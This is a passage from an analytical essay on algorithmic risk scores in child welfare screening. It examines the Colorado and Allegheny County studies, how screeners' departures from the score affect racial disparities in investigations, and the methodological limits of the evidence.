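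The remaining evidence is mostly a comparison of teams after the launch. The average risk score was 11 in both sessions, but the referrals differed in other ways. For example, afternoon teams saw more reports from medical staff and a larger share of children in the lowest and highest risk categories.

The paper's main conclusion is that the score led teams to close more low-risk referrals and had no effect on high-risk ones. In the regression with the most controls, teams were about nine percentage points less likely to screen in a low-risk referral when they used the score. In the raw figures, however, teams screened in more referrals with the score (46 percent) than without it (39 percent). The controls may explain the reversal, but a result that changes direction when they are added depends heavily on choosing the right ones.

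The study also reports that low-risk families became less likely to get a formal investigation and more likely to get a gentler assessment. Formal investigations of low-risk referrals fell by about 16 percentage points in a simple version of the analysis, but by about one point with the full set of controls.

Its evidence on what happened to the children is weaker still. One table shows fewer repeat referrals within two years when teams used the tool, and another shows more. Removals within 75 days were almost three times as common when teams used it, but the numbers were small, roughly 16 children compared with 10. Team leaders also chose whether to open the score. If they opened it more often for worrying referrals, removals would be more common in that group even if the tool had no effect.

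Haim and Vaithianathan also calculate that choosing referrals by score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. This is expected because the developers trained the score to predict removals, while the teams were trying to apply a legal standard to a new allegation. Grimon and Mills judged decisions by hospital visits and found no clear advantage for the algorithm on its own.

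### How confident should a screener be?

These studies give some support to the Allegheny screener who said "I decide whatever I think." Workers know things the score leaves out, and in Allegheny they investigated many families in trouble even when the displayed score was low. The Colorado trial gives no reason to think workers would do better by obeying the score.

But the trial is also evidence against ignoring the score. Workers made decisions with and without it, and the children seem to have been better off when the team could see it. Teams without it closed some high-scoring referrals that they would probably have reconsidered if they had seen the score. A screener who refuses to look at the score, or looks only after making up her mind, may lose most of that benefit.

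In Allegheny, staff seemed better at recognising when a score was too low than when it was too high, so scores that are too high deserve particular care. Pointing to a worrying fact that should raise a low score is easier than proving that a child is safe.

The Colorado result comes from teams of about five people who discussed each referral, so it may not apply to a screener who decides alone. It's also an average over many workers, some of whom may be much better than others at knowing when to disagree with the score. To learn how good her own judgment is, a screener would need to know what happened to the children whose referrals she closed, including any who later went to hospital with an injury.

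## Disagreement with the score and racial disparity

When screeners disagree with a score, they change which families the county investigates, and this can change how many of those families are Black. About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of its referrals involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked whether the county's workers made the racial gap in investigations larger or smaller than it would have been with the score alone.

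### The score alone and the workers' decisions

The researchers used hotline decisions from January 2015 to May 2018, covering the 19 months before the AFST's launch and its first 21 months in use. They left out referrals that the county had to investigate or close automatically. Each record was one child on one referral, and 51,750 records came from after the launch. The researchers counted a child as Black if any of the child's race labels was "Black", and as white only if "white" was the only label.

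The researchers then simulated a county with no human screeners. It would investigate every child whose referral scored 15 or more, the start of the "high" band on the screen, and close the other referrals. They chose this threshold partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as staff had opened. They used the corrected scores, so the software fault from the tool's early days doesn't affect the simulation.

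The table compares this hypothetical policy with what staff did. The last two rows, calculated from the paper's counts, show what would happen with a lower threshold and with investigations only of referrals flagged "mandatory".

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
| Workers with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
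| Score alone, 15 or higher | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| Score alone, 10 or higher | 90.9% | 77.1% | 14 points |
| "Mandatory" flag alone | 36.9% | 22.5% | 14 points |

When workers made the decisions, the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children was less than half of what it would have been using the score alone with a threshold of 15. Workers screened in about nine fewer of every 100 Black children than the score would have, and about two more of every 100 white children.

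### How disagreement shrinks a gap

Suppose 70 of 100 Black children and 50 of 100 white children have high scores. If staff simply follow the score, they screen in 70 percent of the Black children and 50 percent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points.

Suppose workers close 30 percent of the high-scoring referrals in each group because the allegations are minor. That removes 21 Black children and 15 white children, leaving 49 and 35, and the gap falls to 14 points. Workers also hear something worrying about 40 percent of the low-scoring children in each group and screen them in. That adds 12 of the 30 low-scoring Black children and 20 of the 50 low-scoring white children, bringing the totals to 61 and 55 and the gap to 6 points.

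In general, if h is the share of a group with high scores, a is the share of high scorers whom workers close, and b is the share of low scorers whom they screen in, then

screen-in rate = h(1 − a) + (1 − h)b

If a and b are the same for both groups, the gap is

(h for Black children − h for white children) × (1 − a − b)

which here is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 points.

The workers in this example applied the same standards to everyone and didn't need to know any child's race. They didn't need good judgment either, because choosing the same numbers of referrals to close and to open at random would have shrunk the gap by the same amount on average. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that workers disagreed with the score for good reasons.

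### What workers said they were doing

To find out how workers had narrowed the gap, Cheng and colleagues spoke with nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021, during the same visits that Kawakami and colleagues drew on. Cheng's team showed the workers figures on race and screening and asked for their thoughts. The decisions in the data were at least three years old by then, so the workers were partly explaining a pattern the researchers had just shown them.

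Many screeners described weighing everything in the referral together. In one referral the researchers observed, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was 11, which the screener considered low. But some of the children were young, some had serious dental problems, and one had been reported for truancy a month earlier. The screener recommended an investigation and said that one or two of these concerns alone wouldn't have been enough.

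Workers also discounted records that they thought reflected poverty or contact with public agencies. Six screeners and three supervisors believed that the tool scored families with a lot of such contact too high and families with little too low. One screener pointed out that families with private insurance "go to private therapists", whose records the county doesn't have. Workers were sometimes wrong about which records counted, and the county has said that for 45 percent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score. Still, the general concern was reasonable, because Black families in the county have more contact with these agencies on average.

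In another case, a judge asked the agency to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the referral because an investigation would do nothing for a child who was locked up.

Past records can also conflict with current facts in a single referral. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a couple whose records showed past drug problems. A relative had reported that they were using cocaine and had left their one-year-old alone in a filthy house. A worker who visited found the house clean, the mother a year sober and the father employed, but he said he was using drugs again. The old records would have overstated the danger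 from the mother, but perhaps not from the father.

### Deliberate correction for race

None of these reasons mentions race. Four screeners and three supervisors said that they didn't base decisions on it, and one supervisor said, "I have no idea what races people are." Another said that the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome."

Five screeners did think about race, because they believed callers and other agencies treat Black families differently. One said many reports about Black families were "bogus." Another imagined a caller shocked that a Black parent swears at a child, and asked whether the child was actually hurt. A third thought a "colorblind assessment" would be "ignoring the point."

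This kind of correction can also make a screener more worried about a white child. One screener reviewed a referral about a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had spent five years trying to get him to come in but had never reported the family. The screener thought the dentist hadn't reported them because the boy was white. She may have been right, but a dentist can have other reasons for not reporting, and she had no way to check.

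If deliberate correction had driven the overall result, workers should have closed a larger share of high-scoring referrals for Black children than for white children. The paper's figures suggest the opposite. Workers closed about 31 percent of the high-scoring Black children's records and 35 percent of the white children's. They screened in about 45 percent of the lower-scoring Black children and 40 percent of the lower-scoring white children. (The paper says that workers screened in low-scoring white children amounting to 29.5 percent of all white children, but its own totals imply 19.5 percent, and the 40 percent follows from that.)

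On both sides of the threshold, workers were somewhat more likely to investigate a Black child than a white one. If they had treated Black children as they treated white children in the same band, the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 9. The gap shrank because workers departed from the score for more than a third of the children in each group, as in the worked example.

That doesn't prove that workers were biased against Black families. The "high" band covers six scores, and Black children in it more often scored near the top. Their allegations may also have been different. Some screeners may have corrected for bias while others did the reverse. But across the office, attention to the details of each referral explains the smaller gap better than deliberate correction for race does.

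Cheng and colleagues suspect that discussion between workers also helped, because one worker may catch a prejudice that another misses. They did not test this, and they note that much of the discussion was informal and that a few supervisors made most of the final decisions.

### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the score to decisions made before the county had one. They analysed 79,725 general referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, and counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child.

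Their method is difference-in-differences: they take the change in the screen-in rate for Black referrals after the launch and subtract the change for white referrals. In a regression, this is the coefficient β₂ in

y = β₀ × Black + β₁ × Post + β₂ × (Black × Post) + other factors

where y is 1 if staff screened the referral in, and Post is 1 if it arrived after the launch. A negative β₂ means that the gap narrowed. The researchers also recalculated scores for referrals back to January 2013 with the third version of the model, so they could compare families with similar scores before and after.

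| Referrals compared | Gap before the tool | Change in the gap | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general referrals | 10.9 points | −3.3 points | 31% |
| Same score and similar referral details | 6.4 points | −3.1 points | 48% |
| Scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points | 65% |

The racial gap narrowed most among the referrals most likely to fall under the county's default to investigate. This makes sense if staff had been more willing to close high-scoring referrals when the children were white, because the default applies to both groups in the same way. In a 2023 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screen-ins of high-risk referrals about white children rose after the launch. So at the top of the scale, the gap seems to have narrowed at least partly because the county investigated more white families.

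The gap in removals also narrowed. Before the tool, referrals of Black children were more likely to lead to removal within three months. The researchers estimate that the tool cut this difference by 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent, using as a comparison group abuse referrals, which the county always investigates. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

### How secure the before-and-after result is

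The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed the gap around August 2016. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania had widened its definition of child abuse and its list of people who must report it, and the opioid crisis was affecting white families in particular. The researchers adjusted for the type of allegation and the type of caller, and saw no clear trend in the gap before the launch. Cheng and colleagues, whose data show a smaller fall, from 11 to 9 points, thought there were too many other changes to attribute the fall to the tool.

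The overall gap also narrowed sharply in the year of the launch but then widened partway back, while the reduction among the highest-risk referrals lasted. The 2023 draft put the reduction at only 19 percent overall and 83 percent for the top two scores. The draft used data into 2020 and grouped the scores differently, so the estimates depend somewhat on the period and groups chosen.

Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals both before and after the tool's launch, racial gaps varied less from one screener to another after the launch. The tool may have narrowed the widest gaps. But a gap calculated from 20 referrals could easily be off by 20 points by chance, so some of the earlier variation may have been noise.

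Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the tool's developers, still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting company. They disclose these ties, and a journal has now published the study, but the result needs independent confirmation. The earlier evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince partly supports this result. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that the gap in screening had narrowed but the gap in accuracy had possibly widened.

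### Why both findings can be true

The two studies' findings about whether the algorithm or the workers reduced the racial gap can both be true, because the studies use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the score with the score alone, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with workers who had no score. The gap can be 20 points with the score alone, 11 with workers alone and 9 with both.

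A score with a wide racial gap can still help workers narrow the gap in their own decisions. The default for high scores shows how, and why the effect is limited. Suppose 40 of 100 Black families and 20 of 100 white families have top scores. Without the tool, staff investigate 55 percent of the top-scoring Black families and 45 percent of the white ones. If a default raises both rates to 80 percent, the gap among top-scoring families disappears. But the county now investigates ten more Black families and only seven more white ones, so the overall gap grows by three percentage points. For the overall gap to shrink, decisions about families with lower scores have to change too. Rittenhouse and colleagues found some narrowing at every level of risk.

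The gap can also narrow without Black families facing fewer investigations. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the screen-in rate for Black children rose by nine points after the launch, and the gap narrowed only because the rate for white children rose by nearly twelve. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, the rate for Black referrals fell by about four points while the rate for white referrals barely changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a much longer baseline and counted referrals instead of children, which could explain the difference, but we can't confirm that from either paper.

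Logan Stapleton, who co-led the Cheng study and led the group's extended analysis of it in 2022, disputed that the tool had helped Black families. "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families," he said in an article on the Pulitzer Center website. His statement fits the first set of figures better than the second.

Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the Colorado trial in *Better Together?* also found smaller racial disparities when workers had the score, though only 4 percent of the children involved with the agency there were Black.

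### A policy that no county follows

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the score alone is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. They have a point, because the 20-point gap never occurred in Allegheny. But Cheng and colleagues had a practical reason for the comparison. Critics worry that an agency short of money might one day let such a tool decide, and the "mandatory" flag is already a step in that direction because it sets a default that supervisors have to override. If they had never overridden it, the flag alone would have produced a gap of 14 points.

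The workers' gap was narrower than the score's at every threshold tested, but the size of the difference depends on the threshold. The 15-point threshold gives the second-widest gap of any from 10 upwards, so "less than half" is close to the most dramatic comparison available. The Pulitzer Center article describes another simulation with a similar outcome, in which the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others.

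A bigger limitation is that Cheng and colleagues studied the first version of the model, which still included the repeat-call score that over-represented Black children. A simulation with the current model might show a smaller gap. The gap probably wouldn't disappear, since the "mandatory" flag depended only on the removal score and still showed a wide gap.

### Equal rates and correct decisions

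A county that investigates 50 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children could still be visiting the wrong families in both groups. It could also be failing one group, if more children in that group are in danger. Poverty is strongly linked to maltreatment, so some difference in investigation rates may reflect a difference in need. Baron, Doyle and colleagues explain that a raw racial gap can come from factors researchers left out as well as from discrimination.

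Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to isolate the part of the gap that need can't explain. Using a method that Jason Baron and other economists had applied in Michigan, they compared Black and white referrals with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they measured by whether a child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. The unwarranted gap fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points before the tool to 6 or 7 after it. But if officials remove Black children more readily, the researchers will have counted some of that readiness as need.

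The same problem affects their argument that the tool improved decisions for both groups. The share of referrals that were closed but followed by a removal within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18 percent for both groups, although they became more common among the abuse referrals that the tool didn't affect. These signs are encouraging, but investigations that didn't end in removal became more common among the highest-risk referrals, and it is unknown whether they helped or harmed the families.

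By Cheng and colleagues' measure of accuracy, the score alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, while workers were right for 46.5 percent. They counted a screen-in as correct if someone reported the child again within two months or the agency removed the child within two years, and a closure as correct if neither happened. The researchers warn that such comparisons may measure "workers' performance on a game that they are not playing," since workers were judging immediate safety rather than predicting these outcomes. The outcomes also depend partly on the screening decision itself.

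Researchers would need to know how an investigation affects a child to say which families the county should have investigated. Rittenhouse and others are now studying this in Allegheny using investigations of children whose scores fall around the high-risk threshold.
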